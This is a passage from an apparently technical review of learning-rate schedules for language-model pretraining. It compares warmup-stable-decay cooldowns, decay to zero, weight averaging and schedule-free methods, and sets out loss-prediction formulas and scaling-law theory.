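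Each of the five models still takes as much compute as it would have alone, so the 160-billion-token model still requires training on 160 billion tokens. The set as a whole takes less compute than five separate runs. This reduces the compute needed to measure the compute-performance frontier but does not move the frontier.

In *Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations*, Hägele, Bakouch and colleagues (2024) estimated how much compute this would have saved Hoffmann and colleagues in their Chinchilla experiments. They assumed that every model size had runs at 10, 15, 20 and 25 tokens per parameter, and replaced these with one trunk per size and 10% cooldowns. This would have cut the compute from 5.59 × 10²³ to 2.36 × 10²³ FLOP, a ratio of 0.42, which matches the formula above. The method has since become common in scaling-law research. Bryant and Liu, for instance,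 used it in three of their four sets of experiments.

A simpler variant, WSD-S, saves slightly more. Wen and colleagues resume training at the high rate from the cooled model itself, so no cooldown is wasted. For horizons of 50, 100 and 200 billion tokens, separate cosine runs need 350 billion tokens in total, WSD with 10% cooldowns needs 215 billion, and WSD-S needs 200 billion. In models of 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters, the largest gap in loss between WSD-S and a separate cosine run was 0.006. At a loss of 2.5, that gap equals about 5% of the compute by the Chinchilla constants. However, Wen and colleagues used one peak rate per model size for all schedules, so the gap between well-tuned versions could be larger or smaller.

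### How long to cool down, and along what curve

Hägele and colleagues tuned the peak rate separately for each schedule. In their main comparison, they trained a model with 210 million parameters using either a cosine that ended at 10% of the peak or a constant rate that fell linearly to zero over the last 20% of the run. The two schedules reached nearly the same final loss at several training lengths. The best constant rate was about half the best cosine peak. They again found nearly equal losses for eight model sizes from 33 to 360 million parameters, each trained at roughly 10, 20 and 30 tokens per parameter.

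A larger model, with 1 billion parameters and 100 billion training tokens, also scored about the same on benchmarks with either schedule, averaging 46.20 with the linear cooldown and 46.26 with cosine. At 8 billion parameters the losses matched too, but training used only 12 billion tokens, or 1.5 per parameter, so the result is weak evidence about the longer runs typical for models of that size.

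Lengthening the cooldown helps up to a point. For a model with 124 million parameters, the constant schedule overtook cosine once the cooldown reached somewhere between 10% and 20% of the run, and much longer cooldowns added little. Long runs may need a smaller fraction. In one run of 200,000 updates, a cooldown of 10,000, or 5%, nearly matched cosine, which suggests that the benefit depends on the absolute number of cooldown updates rather than their share of the run. Wen and colleagues found hardly any difference between cooldowns of 8% and 12%. In one of their runs, though, the cooldown began just after a spike in the loss, and the final loss was 0.02 worse.

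*IMU-1* (2026), a report on a small language model, describes a much sharper dependence on cooldown length. WSD with a 20% cooldown had the same reported training loss as cosine, 3.125, but was 0.109 worse with 10% and 0.047 worse with 30%. These numbers are doubtful because the run with the 10% cooldown ended with a higher loss than the run with no cooldown, which contradicts nearly every other experiment. The losses are also all multiples of 1/64, as they would be if the software had recorded them in a low-precision number format, so the match at 20% means only that the two losses agreed to within about 0.016.

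Evidence on the shape of the cooldown is more consistent. Hägele and colleagues tried five curves and found 1 − √u the best at two learning rates and with cooldowns of 10% and 20%. They also varied the exponent in 1 − uᵃ. Exponents of 0.1 and 0.2 did noticeably worse because they leave the rate very low for most of the cooldown, but the others performed about equally well. *WSM* (2025) also reports that 1 − √u did best on benchmarks for Ling-lite, a model that had trained on 7 trillion tokens before a cooldown of 100 billion. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* reports choosing this curve too. In its trials, cooldown length mattered much more than whether the rate ended at zero or at the usual minimum for cosine.

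These comparisons favoured WSD by letting its rate fall to zero while the cosine stopped at a tenth of its peak. When Hägele and colleagues let the cosine fall to zero or nearly so, it matched the best cooldown. Part of WSD's apparent advantage therefore comes from its lower final rate. On the benchmarks for the 1-billion-parameter model, the cosine to zero scored lowest, at 45.88, and Hägele and colleagues suspect that such a model stops improving too early. But the difference is about 0.4 points, and they had cut the large benchmarks to 1,000 questions.

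### Decay to zero

In *Straight to Zero*, Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025) varied the final rate, the shape of the decay and the peak rate separately. The table gives the loss on held-out text for a 610-million-parameter model trained on 20 tokens per parameter.

| Peak rate | Constant | Cosine to 10% | Linear to 10% | Cosine to zero | Linear to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0081 | 3.035 | failed | 2.667 | 2.611 | 2.605 |
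| 0.0040 | 2.850 | 2.604 | 2.606 | 2.574 | 2.571 |
| 0.0020 | 2.768 | 2.590 | 2.591 | 2.578 | 2.573 |
| 0.0010 | 2.722 | 2.598 | 2.600 | 2.595 | 2.590 |
| 0.00051 | 2.711 | 2.634 | 2.635 | 2.637 | 2.633 |
| 0.00025 | 2.739 | 2.707 | 2.710 | 2.717 | 2.714 |

With each schedule at its best peak rate, linear decay to zero reaches a loss of 2.571 and linear decay to 10% reaches 2.591. This 0.77% difference is equivalent to about 16% of the compute under the Chinchilla constants, which are only a rough guide for other data. The final rate matters far more than the shape of the decay. Linear and cosine decay to zero differ by only 0.003, about as much as identical runs vary, although linear has the lower loss at all six peak rates.

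The table also shows that decay to zero works best with a higher peak rate, and that at the lowest peak rate it does worse than decay to 10%. A researcher who tunes the peak for one schedule and then tries the other at the same peak may therefore reach the wrong conclusion about which is better.

Short trial runs can also mislead, because decay to zero helps more as the number of tokens per parameter grows. At 2 tokens per parameter, a model with 111 million parameters did worse with decay to zero at every peak rate. A 610-million-parameter model began to benefit at around 4 tokens per parameter. At 200, the smaller model's best loss with decay to zero was 1.6% below its best with decay to 10%. Bergsma and colleagues attribute the trend to gradient noise, which is the main obstacle for a larger share of the run when there are more tokens per parameter.

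Their 610-million-parameter model reached a lower loss after 80 tokens per parameter with decay to zero than after 200 with decay to 10% of the peak learning rate. The shorter run used about 49 billion tokens instead of 122 billion, and 1.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP instead of 4.5 × 10²⁰, or 60% less compute. They add that Meta, which trained Llama 2 7B on 286 tokens per parameter with decay to 10%, could probably have saved most of that compute by decaying to zero.

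The 60% probably overstates what a careful team would save. Both runs used the same peak learning rate, which came from tuning a small model, and by 200 tokens per parameter the best peak for decay to 10% is lower. In the 111-million-parameter model, the advantage of decay to zero at that length was 2.8% at the shared peak but 1.6% when each schedule had its own best peak. The saving also applies to a model of fixed size that is already far past 20 tokens per parameter, where each further token lowers the loss very little, so even a small reduction in loss takes a great many tokens. On the frontier, where the model can grow as well, the same reduction takes less extra compute.

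Bergsma and colleagues also tested WSD on the 610-million-parameter model at 80 tokens per parameter, with a cooldown to zero over the last 22.5% of updates. WSD beat decay to 10%, which is consistent with Hägele and colleagues' results, but linear decay to zero beat WSD by 0.84%. That gap is larger than expected from Hägele and colleagues' results, in which the best cooldown matched cosine decay to zero. The different cooldown shapes may explain some of the gap.

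The best constant rate also fell as runs got longer, so WSD does not entirely remove the need to choose a horizon. The formula for the rate before the cooldown doesn't include the length of the run, but the best η_max depends on it. A trunk with branches at 10 and 160 billion tokens has a single rate, which can't be ideal for both.

### What the river valley predicts

In the river-valley account, the weights' progress downstream depends on the sum of the learning rates so far, while the extra loss from bouncing depends only on the current rate. Wen and colleagues proved approximate versions of both statements for plain stochastic gradient descent in a valley with a straight floor and no noise along it. Language models are trained with AdamW or a more elaborate optimizer, and nobody knows how straight their valley floors are.

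The account predicts a sharp drop in loss during a cooldown. It also predicts some further progress downstream, because the cooldown's learning rates add to the sum. This second prediction motivated WSD-S, which keeps that progress instead of rolling back to the point before the cooldown. For the same total compute, WSD-S did slightly better than WSD in nearly all tests.

Wen and colleagues also propose a source for the valley. They suggest that large steps do little harm where a text allows only one continuation, because the model only has to raise its probability, but overshoot where many are possible, because the model has to match their proportions. They built a toy language in which each city has its own distribution of residents' names, and proved that the steepness of the loss for a city at the best setting equals 1 − Σp², where the p are the probabilities of the names. This is zero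 if everyone has the same name and grows as the names become more varied. In a GPT-2 model that they trained further on such data, a cooldown tended to help more for cities with more varied names, with a moderate correlation of 0.39. For the predictable cities, the run without a cooldown did slightly better.

But the account does not predict the best peak rate. If a cooldown removes the bouncing, only the sum of the rates should matter, so a higher constant rate should be better until training becomes unstable. Hägele and colleagues found that the best constant rate was about half the best cosine peak. A cosine schedule that decays to 10% of its peak averages 55% of that peak. WSD with a 20% linear cooldown averages 90% of its own peak, which is 45% of the cosine peak when WSD's peak is half as high. By this measure, the tuned WSD run travelled a little less far down the river than the tuned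 cosine run, yet it finished at about the same loss. So once both schedules are tuned, WSD's results don't seem to come from covering more distance.

The account also doesn't explain why a long linear decay beats a short cooldown. Its model of a valley with a few very steep directions and one nearly flat one may be too crude. If there are also directions of intermediate steepness, the weights would settle slowly along them, and a short cooldown might end before they settled.

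### Averaging the weights instead

A cooldown reduces jitter by shrinking the steps, while averaging the weights of several checkpoints reduces it by letting their deviations partly cancel. If K checkpoints scatter independently around the valley floor, their average has 1/K of the variance of a single checkpoint and so, in a parabolic valley, 1/K of the extra loss. However, the average lags behind the run, lying roughly where the run was half an averaging window ago. Averaging takes almost no extra compute and doesn't require deciding when to stop.

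In experiments by Hägele and colleagues, averaging the weights over up to 2,500 updates greatly improved a model trained at a constant rate, but it still fell short of a cooldown. *Anytime Pretraining* (2026), however, reports that with averaging, the losses of models with 150 and 300 million parameters stayed close to those of well-tuned cosine runs. These models trained at a constant rate or at one proportional to 1/√t, with a running average that counted recent updates more heavily. The result held from the Chinchilla number of tokens up to 32 times that number for the smaller model and 16 times for the larger.

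These methods leave the training path alone and average it from outside. Schedule-free training, which Aaron Defazio and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses the average during training. It keeps two sets of weights, z and x, and computes each gradient at a third point y between them:

y = (1 − β)z + βx,
z ← z − γG(y),
x ← (1 − c)x + cz.

Here G(y) is the optimizer's step direction, computed from the gradient at y, and γ is the step size. The weights z take full-sized steps, and the weights x are their running average, which serves as the final model. With c = 1/(t + 1), x is a plain average of every z. With β at about 0.9, the optimizer computes gradients at a point close to x but shifted slightly towards z. Averaging a whole run without this mixing works very badly.

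The original method failed with large batches. Defazio (2026), in *ScheduleFree+*, reproduced the problem in a model with 120 million parameters trained on about 8 billion tokens. The method's loss rose sharply at batches of 2 million tokens, while the loss with AdamW and linear decay did not until about 4 million. The method failed because it omitted AdamW's momentum, a running average of recent gradients, which had brought no benefit in early tests on small models. Larger batches need larger steps, which become unstable sooner without momentum. To check this, Defazio held the batch at half a million tokens and varied the learning rate. At low rates, training reached the same loss with and without momentum, but at high rates it diverged only without momentum. Restoring momentum allowed the method to use batches as large as AdamW can.

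ScheduleFree+ also changes the step size. An average of points on a sphere lies inside the sphere, so averaging shrinks the weights. In networks that rescale their internal signals, smaller weights lead to larger gradients and, in effect, larger steps. Defazio compensates by dividing the step by the size of the gradient, and sets the rest of the step size from the current loss, so the learning rate needs no tuning.

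How well this works depends on the length of the run. At 20 tokens per parameter, ScheduleFree+ beat WSD at every size from 120 million to 2 billion parameters, but finished slightly behind linear decay to zero for the larger models. At 100 tokens per parameter, it again beat WSD at every size and lost to linear decay only at 2 billion parameters. At 1,000 tokens per parameter, it beat linear decay in all four models, from 120 million to 1 billion parameters. For the 120-million-parameter model, linear decay needed a run 45% longer to reach the same loss.

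Defazio did not compare ScheduleFree+ directly with cosine, but found that a tuned cosine at best ties with linear decay. In earlier evaluations that Defazio cites, the original ScheduleFree beat cosine at medium batch sizes. Hägele and colleagues, however, found that a cooldown matched or beat the original ScheduleFree, whose loss could rise towards the end of training if the momentum settings were badly chosen.

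The long runs are the most interesting for laboratories that train small models far past 20 tokens per parameter. For these runs, Defazio raised β from 0.8 to 0.965 along a curve that depends on the planned length of training, so the method needed to know that length in advance, which it was designed to avoid. With β fixed, it still beat the schedules at this length. Model size is a greater concern, because in the shorter runs the advantage over linear decay disappeared as models grew, and the largest model at 1,000 tokens per parameter had only 1 billion parameters.

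### Averaging changes the best final rate

If averaging removes some of the jitter, the final learning rate may not need to fall as low. Ousherovitch and Wang tested this in *Terminal Shrinkage Averaging Reveals a Schedule-Estimator Interaction in LLM Pretraining* (September 2026) with NanoChat, an open-source program for training small language models. Their final model combined the last weights, weighted at 45%, with the average of eight recent checkpoints, including the last, weighted at 55%. They lowered the learning rate to 5%, 10% or 15% of its peak, held it there, and repeated every run with five different orderings of the data.

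Raising the final learning rate from 5% to 15% made the last weights worse by 0.0038 bits per byte, a measure of loss per byte of text, but improved the mixture by 0.0008. The gap between these two effects was about half as large with plain AdamW in place of NanoChat's combination of optimizers. At the 5% setting, a full average of the eight checkpoints did worse than the last weights alone, presumably because the average lags behind the latest weights.

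They also derived the effect for a single noisy step on a parabola. If the final model is a weighted average, with weight α on the midpoint between the points before and after the step and 1 − α on the point after it, the best step size grows by a factor of 1/(1 − α/2), which is 2 when α = 1.

So the best final learning rate depends on whether the trainer keeps the last weights or an average. The experiments that favored decay to zero kept the last weights, so their result may not hold for an averaged model. But the evidence that this choice matters comes from very short runs, which trained 286 million parameters on 98 million tokens, about a third of a token per parameter. Bergsma and colleagues found that decay to zero was harmful even at 2 tokens per parameter.

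Ousherovitch and Wang also trained a deeper model on about 9 tokens per parameter, with three random seeds. The mixture and the 15% final rate together improved the loss by 0.00065 bits per byte, or 0.09%. They changed both at once, so how much each contributed is unknown. In the same experiment, a control run with a schedule about 4% longer than the run had a loss 0.0014 higher than with a schedule of the right length. Matching the schedule to the run therefore improved the loss about twice as much as the new method did. This suggests that a mismatch far below the 25% at which Hoffmann and colleagues saw clear harm can still raise the loss.

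### Schedules in large open models

GPT-3, Gopher, Chinchilla and Llama 2 were all trained with a cosine decay of the learning rate to 10% of its peak. Several developers have since moved to schedules with a long constant phase. DeepSeek lowered the rate in steps for its first large language model in 2024. *Functional Scaling Laws in Kernel Regression* (2025) describes a step schedule that keeps the rate at its peak for 80% of the run, then at about 32% of the peak for the next tenth and 10% for the last tenth.

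*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a schedule closer to WSD. For the smaller of its two models, Flash, the learning rate rose for 2,000 updates, stayed at 2.7 × 10⁻⁴ for most of the 32 trillion training tokens, and fell along a cosine to 2.7 × 10⁻⁵ near the end. The larger model, Pro, followed largely the same schedule, with a peak rate of 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ and a final rate of 2.0 × 10⁻⁵. Defazio also counts Kimi K2, a 2025 model from the Chinese company Moonshot, among the models trained with a schedule like WSD.

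Smaller projects have made similar choices. In the *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report*, the learning rate for the standard models fell to zero over a cooldown of 100,000 updates in the first phase of training. The 1.9-billion-parameter model in the *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) had a cooldown of 400 billion tokens to 1% of the peak rate.

DeepSeek's final rate of 10% conflicts with the small-scale evidence for decaying to zero. It is hard to tell whether this made the models worse, since none of the comparisons above comes near their size or training length. The optimizers also differ, as DeepSeek-V4 trained partly with Muon, while Bergsma and colleagues tested only AdamW. A low final rate may also make later fine-tuning less effective. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) argues for leaving out the decay when the model will be fine-tuned.

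The reports on these models are poor evidence about the schedules, because developers often change the training data during the cooldown. The Index team, for example, sharply raised the share of carefully selected text. The model's benchmark scores kept improving throughout the cooldown, but either the lower learning rate or the better text could explain the improvement.

### When the length of the run is fixed

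When the model size, dataset and compute budget are already fixed, a laboratory gains little from being able to stop training at any time, and the evidence favours linear decay to zero. Bergsma and colleagues found it 0.84% better than WSD at 80 tokens per parameter. At a loss of 2.5, that difference is equivalent to about 19% more compute by the Chinchilla constants. Defazio also reports that WSD consistently performed worse than linear decay over the same training length. Cosine decay to zero is nearly as good as linear. Cosine decay that stops at 10% of the peak learning rate is harder to justify for runs of 20 tokens per parameter or more, unless the trainer plans to average the weights.

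Linear decay to zero also makes tuning easier. Bergsma and colleagues found that its best peak rate barely changed as the number of tokens grew, and changed less with the batch size than under decay to 10%, so settings from small trial runs carry over better. But training must remain stable at a high peak rate. When they first tried decay to zero in NanoGPT, another small open-source training program, decay to 10% performed better at the default rate, and raising the rate made training diverge. Decay to zero performed better only after they switched to more precise arithmetic.

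The shared trunk can still be the better choice if the laboratory needs models at several training lengths. Suppose WSD needs 19% more compute than linear decay to reach a given loss at every horizon. In the earlier example with five doubling horizons, the trunk and its cooldowns would then take about 226 billion tokens, instead of 190 billion, to match five separate linear runs. Those runs would take 310 billion tokens, so the trunk would still save 27%.

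## Formulas that predict the loss of any learning-rate schedule

Most comparisons of cosine, linear and WSD schedules used one model size or a narrow range of sizes. A laboratory planning a run a thousand times larger also needs to know whether a schedule's advantage will grow with scale. That depends on whether the schedule changes the slope of the compute-performance frontier or only shifts it by a constant factor. Nobody can test every schedule at every scale, so researchers have looked for formulas that predict the loss from the whole list of learning rates. In a simplified model of training, lowering the rate to zero gives a steeper frontier than keeping it constant, and the common decay shapes mostly give the same slope. The evidence from real networks is more limited, and some of it suggests that the schedule only shifts the frontier.

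### Two fitted formulas

The Chinchilla formula has no term for the schedule. Tissue, Wang and Wang (2024), in *Scaling Law with Learning Rate Annealing*, added one. They describe the loss after k updates as

L(k) = L₀ + A·S₁^(−α) − B·S₂,

where L₀, A, α and B are fitted constants. S₁ is the sum of all the learning rates so far, a rough measure of how far the weights have travelled. The first two terms are therefore a Chinchilla-style power law with the sum of the rates in place of the number of tokens. S₂ accounts for the extra drop in loss when the rate comes down. A reduction of Δη made m updates ago adds

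Δη(1 + λ + λ² + … + λᵐ)

to S₂, where λ is usually between 0.99 and 0.999. With λ = 0.999, the benefit of a reduction builds up over a few thousand updates and levels off at 1,000Δη.

Tissue and colleagues based the gradual build-up on an experiment in which they lowered the learning rate linearly and then raised it again. The loss kept falling for 300 to 1,100 updates after the rate began to rise, and it fell for longer when the rate had been lowered faster.

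They fitted the constants to two runs of 20,000 updates, one with a constant rate and one with a cosine schedule, and then predicted the loss curves of runs of 50,000 to 60,000 updates. The mean error was 0.15% for a constant rate, 0.16% for cosine, 0.24% for WSD and 0.32% for a schedule that repeatedly raised and lowered the rate. At a loss of 2.7, an error of 0.2% is about 0.005, equivalent to 3.5% of the compute by the Chinchilla constants. An error of this size is small enough to distinguish decay to zero from decay to 10% of the peak, whose losses differed by 0.02 in the experiments of Bergsma and colleagues, but too large to distinguish linear from cosine decay to zero, whose losses differed by 0.003.

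The formula also fails badly when used to design a schedule. For any given sum of learning rates, S₂ is largest when the whole reduction is a single drop to zero shortly before the end. The predicted loss keeps falling after that drop, even though the weights can't change when the learning rate is zero. Luo, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-Power Law for Loss Curve Prediction Across Learning Rate Schedules*, proved that minimizing the predicted loss leads to this kind of schedule.

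Their own formula avoids the problem by measuring the time since a reduction in learning rates instead of updates:

L(k) = L₀ + A·S₁^(−α) − B Σⱼ (ηⱼ₋₁ − ηⱼ)·[1 − (1 + C·ηⱼ^(−γ)·Sⱼ)^(−β)].

Here S₁ includes the warmup, and Sⱼ is the sum of the rates from update j onward. The bracket is near 0 just after a reduction in the rate and approaches 1 as training continues, so each reduction eventually lowers the loss by B times its size. This is the same proportionality as in the toy parabola. If the rate drops to zero, Sⱼ and the predicted benefit both stop growing.

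Luo and colleagues developed their formula by studying runs with a single drop in the learning rate. They compared each with a constant-rate run at the point where both had the same sum of learning rates, and found that the gap in loss grew as a power law, while the formula of Tissue and colleagues implies an exponential. They then fitted all seven constants to at most three runs, with constant, cosine and single-drop schedules, and predicted the loss curves of other schedules, including WSD. The average error was 0.0039 for a model with 25 million parameters, 0.0038 for 100 million and 0.0053 for 400 million, compared with 0.0047, 0.0068 and 0.0071 for the formula of Tissue and colleagues on the same curves.

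Fitting whole loss curves also saves compute, because the fit can use every point on a curve. The formula predicted the final loss of a cosine run of 128,000 updates after being fitted to one constant and one cosine run of 24,000 updates each. A Chinchilla-style fit to the final losses of six cosine runs used about five times as much compute, and its error was more than three times as large.

### A schedule found by search

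Luo and colleagues next treated every learning rate in a run as a separate variable and searched for the values that minimized the predicted final loss. They fixed the peak at 3 × 10⁻⁴ and did not let the rate rise after the warmup. The result resembled WSD, although none of the runs used to fit the formula had followed that schedule. For a 400-million-parameter model trained on 12 billion tokens, the rate stayed at its peak for most of the run, then fell to less than a twentieth of the peak, roughly as (1 − u)^1.5, where u is the completed fraction of the cooldown.

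In real training runs, this schedule reached a loss more than 0.02 lower than cosine's, equivalent to about 13% of the compute at a loss near 2.7. It also beat WSD with linear and exponential cooldowns, even after a search for the best cooldown length. Part of the gain over cosine may come from the lower final learning rate. But lowering the final rate of the WSD schedules to near zero did not close their gap with this schedule, so the shape of the cooldown seems to matter too.

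Luo and colleagues found that the formula's predictions were slightly off on long runs and at high peak learning rates. Each fit also holds for only one model and one peak rate, which is a bigger limitation for working out a schedule's slope. The best peak rate may change with the length of the run, and the slope depends on how well the schedule does when the peak rate changes too.

### Learning and forgetting in intrinsic time

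*Functional Scaling Laws in Kernel Regression* derives a formula of the same kind from a problem simple enough to solve, linear regression on a very large number of fixed features. The model is trained by plain stochastic gradient descent on fresh, noisy examples. Unlike the river valley, this problem's loss surface has directions of every steepness.

Two exponents, q and s, describe the problem. The steepness of direction j is j^(−q), with q greater than 1, so the directions flatten faster as j increases when q is large. Direction j contributes j^(−1−sq) to the initial loss, where a larger s means an easier task. When s is small, much of what the model has to learn lies in flat directions, where learning is slow.

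The first step is to replace the number of updates with intrinsic time, the sum of the learning rates so far:

τₖ = η₁ + η₂ + … + ηₖ.

Without noise, the error in a direction of steepness h shrinks as e^(−2hτ), whatever schedule produced τ. After intrinsic time τ, the model has learned the directions steeper than about 1/τ, which are those with j below τ^(1/q). Adding up the loss in the remaining directions gives the signal-learning term, S(τ) = τ^(−s), which is a power law even though the error in each direction shrinks exponentially.

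The second step is to calculate the effect of noise. An update with learning rate η adds random error in every direction, which raises the loss in proportion to η². Later training shrinks that error, quickly in steep directions and slowly in flat ones. Summing over directions again gives a power law. After a further intrinsic time τ, the fraction of the increase in loss that remains is K(τ) = τ^(−(2 − 1/q)). The paper calls K the forgetting kernel. Both power laws hold for τ well above 1.

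Together, for a run of T updates, the loss above its irreducible level is

L − E ≈ S(τ_T) + Σₖ K(τ_T − τₖ)·ηₖ²,

where ≈ means equal up to a constant factor. This is the functional scaling law. A high learning rate helps in two ways, by speeding up learning and by giving earlier noise more intrinsic time to fade. Its cost is fresh noise, which matters most near the end because little time remains to forget it.

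With a constant learning rate η, intrinsic time is ηT and the noise adds up to a multiple of η, so the formula gives a loss above E of about (ηT)^(−s) + η. As η increases, the first term falls and the second rises, and they balance when η is proportional to T^(−s/(s+1)). The loss above E then falls as T^(−s/(s+1)), which is the steepest slope a constant rate can achieve, even when it is tuned for each run length.

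### When the decay should begin

In *Optimal Learning Rate Schedules under Functional Scaling Laws*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched for the best schedule among all those that keep the learning rate below a fixed limit, above which training becomes unstable.

Suppose first that the total intrinsic time is fixed and only its distribution over the run can vary. Covering a small amount dτ of intrinsic time at learning rate η takes dτ/η updates and leaves noise of K·η·dτ at the end, so a higher rate needs fewer updates but leaves more noise. For a given number of updates, the final noise is lowest when η is proportional to 1/√K. The rate should therefore be low where noise would persist and high where it would fade.

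Now let R be the intrinsic time still to come. The rule becomes η ∝ R^(1 − 1/(2q)), and since η is also the speed at which R runs out, solving for R gives R ∝ (T − k)^(2q) and

η ∝ (1 − k/T)^(2q−1).

The exponent depends on q alone. With q = 2, the rate falls as the cube of the remaining fraction of the run.

With this shape, the loss above E is about τ^(−s) + τ^(1/q)/T, where τ is now the total intrinsic time. This loss is smallest when τ is proportional to T^(q/(1+sq)). The average learning rate is τ/T, so if s is greater than 1 − 1/q, it falls as runs get longer, and the limit on the learning rate eventually no longer constrains the schedule. Li and colleagues call tasks that meet this condition easy. On these tasks, the best schedule decays from the start, and the loss above E falls as T^(−sq/(sq+1)).

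If s is less than 1 − 1/q, the ideal average rate would grow with the length of the run and soon exceed the limit. The best schedule for such a hard task holds the rate at the limit for most of the run and then decays it with the same exponent, 2q − 1, because decaying earlier would lose intrinsic time that the task needs. This schedule is WSD without the warmup, and the loss above E falls as T^(−s).

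Take s = 0.3 and q = 2. The boundary is at 0.5, so the task is hard. The ideal average rate would grow as T^0.25. The share of the run spent on the decay should shrink as

T^(−((1 − 1/q) − s)/(2 − 1/q)) = T^(−0.2/1.5) = T^(−0.133).

Ignoring constants, this is 0.29 of a run of 10,000 updates, or about 2,900 updates, and 0.16 of a run of 1 million, or about 158,000. Hägele and colleagues had found that a cooldown of 5% was nearly enough in a run of 200,000 updates. Consistent with this, the theory implies that longer runs can use a smaller share for the decay, though the number of decay updates must still grow.

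The same example shows how much a change of slope could help. The loss above E falls as T^(−0.231) with the best constant rate and as T^(−0.3) with the best schedule. A constant-rate run therefore needs about T^1.3 updates to match a scheduled run of T updates, and the ratio of their lengths doubles with every tenfold increase in T. *Functional Scaling Laws in Kernel Regression* also covers the case where model size grows with the compute budget. The slopes in compute are then 0.167 for a constant rate and 0.200 for WSD, and the compute multiplier grows by 58% with each tenfold increase in compute.

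### Many shapes, one slope

A schedule can achieve the same slope without matching the exact shape. Li and colleagues considered schedules with a fixed shape, such as linear or cosine, and let the trainer tune only the peak rate for each run length. For these schedules, the slope depends on how the shape ends. Suppose that near the end the rate is proportional to (1 − k/T)^p. The remaining noise then comes mainly from early noise that the model has not forgotten, which contributes about τ^(1/q)/T, and fresh noise from the last updates, which contributes about τ^(1/(p+1))/T. The larger contribution determines the slope. Once p exceeds q − 1, the fresh noise is the smaller of the two, and reducing it further improves the loss by at most a constant factor.

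Linear decay has p = 1, and so does a 1 − √u cooldown, which is almost straight near its end. Cosine decay to zero has p = 2. Linear decay therefore achieves the best slope for every task with q below 2, and cosine decay does so for every task with q below 3. Hard tasks don't need a long constant phase to achieve this slope either, because a cosine schedule loses only a constant fraction of intrinsic time early on.

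When q is larger than p + 1, the slope the schedule can reach stops improving as q grows, which Li and colleagues call schedule-induced capacity saturation. A large q means that the model forgets noise quickly, but a decay that ends too slowly keeps adding noise too fast for the model to benefit from this. Saturation does not reduce the slope if the task is hard enough for learning to remain the slower process. With cosine, saturation reduces the slope only if q exceeds 3 and s exceeds 2/3.

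The table shows the results of applying their formulas to four tasks. Each entry is the exponent with which the loss above E falls as the run gets longer, so a higher exponent is better.

| s | q | Constant rate | Linear to zero | Cosine to zero | Best schedule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2 | 0.231 | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.300 |
| 0.3 | 5 | 0.231 | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.300 |
| 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.500 | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0.600 |
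| 0.8 | 5 | 0.444 | 0.615 | 0.706 | 0.800 |

Li and colleagues simulated the task in the last row, averaging 500 training runs and tuning the peak learning rate for each training length. The loss with a cosine schedule followed the saturated slope predicted for it, while the loss with a decay of p = 4.2 followed the best slope.

A schedule that ends at a fixed fraction of its peak learning rate has p = 0, just like a constant rate, so by the same theorem, cosine decay to 10% must eventually have the slope in the constant-rate column. Its lower final rate makes the fresh noise much smaller, so the penalty may appear only in long runs. This fits what Bergsma and colleagues found: decay to zero helped more as the number of tokens per parameter grew, and hurt in their shortest runs.

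### Schedules that ignore the horizon

All the shapes above stretch with the length of the run. Older theory often used schedules that depend only on the number of updates so far, k, such as a rate proportional to k^(−a). These don't require the trainer to choose the run length in advance, but they have a worse slope, even if the trainer retunes the starting rate for every run length.

With a between 0 and 1, the learning rate falls from η₀ to η₀T^(−a) over T updates, and the intrinsic time τ is about η₀T^(1−a). The final rate is therefore about τ/T. Because the rate never rises, the remaining noise is at least proportional to the final rate, so the loss above E is at least about τ^(−s) + τ/T. No choice of τ makes this sum fall faster than T^(−s/(s+1)), the same power law that a constant rate gives. Faster decay lowers the noise but leaves too little intrinsic time for learning. Li and colleagues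 proved that, under mild conditions, every fixed, non-increasing schedule has this problem.

The result applies only when the final model uses the last weights rather than an average. Earlier theory had shown that averaging the weights gives the best slope on easy tasks and the same T^(−s) on hard ones. The result is therefore consistent with the good performance reported in *Anytime Pretraining*, which relied on averaging.

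WSD avoids the barrier because the start of its cooldown depends on the horizon. On a hard task, the best peak rate is the stability limit at every run length, so one constant-rate trunk suits all the branches. On an easy task, the best peak rate falls as runs get longer, so a shared trunk has the wrong rate for at least some of them.

### Two related theories

Bordelon and Mori derived the same two regimes by a different method in *Theory of Optimal Learning Rate Schedules and Scaling Laws* (February 2026). Their random-feature model is close to the regression problem above, and their two exponents translate directly into q and 1 + sq. Once translated, their results agree with those above on the boundary between regimes, the decay exponent 2q − 1, the shrinking decay share and the slopes. They also computed the best schedules numerically from an exact equation for their model's loss, without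 the approximations needed for the formulas, and found the predicted slopes. With s = 0.5 and q = 5, for example, the exponent was 1/3 for the best constant rate and 1/2 for the best schedule.

They offer this as an alternative to the river-valley explanation of WSD's success. In their account, a long constant phase is the best way to divide a limited number of updates between learning and removing noise. They also found that scheduling momentum along with the learning rate gives a steeper slope on hard tasks than even the best learning-rate schedule alone, though they have no formula for the improvement.

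In 2025, Schaipp and colleagues compared schedules for large models with the theory of convex optimization, which covers losses without separate valleys or hills. According to Li and colleagues, the work supports delaying the decay but does not explain what shape it should have. The power-law theories can explain the shape because they make the stronger assumption that the loss has a specific mixture of steep and flat directions.

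### Tests on real networks

Li and colleagues tested the predicted difference between easy and hard tasks on small neural networks, using a constant rate followed by a linear decay. A two-layer network learned either a smooth curve or a jagged one. The best schedule for the smooth curve decayed throughout the run, while the best for the jagged curve decayed only over the second half. They also trained a standard image network to sort the same pictures into either 100 classes or two, animals and everything else. After the warmup, the two-class task did best with decay throughout, and the 100-class task did best with decay over the last 40% of the remaining run. Both results match the predicted direction, but the image result comes from only three short runs per setting.

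Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) compared loss curves across model sizes in *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks*. They trained transformers with about 10 to 80 million parameters on sequences of image data and chess moves, training larger models for longer according to the compute-optimal rule for each task. For every run, they subtracted the irreducible loss, then divided the remaining loss by its final value and the training time by its total. The scaled curves for all the model sizes fell on top of one another, with a different common curve for each schedule. When the learning rate decayed to zero, the scaled curves of models of different sizes agreed more closely late in training than the unscaled curves of identical models with different random seeds.

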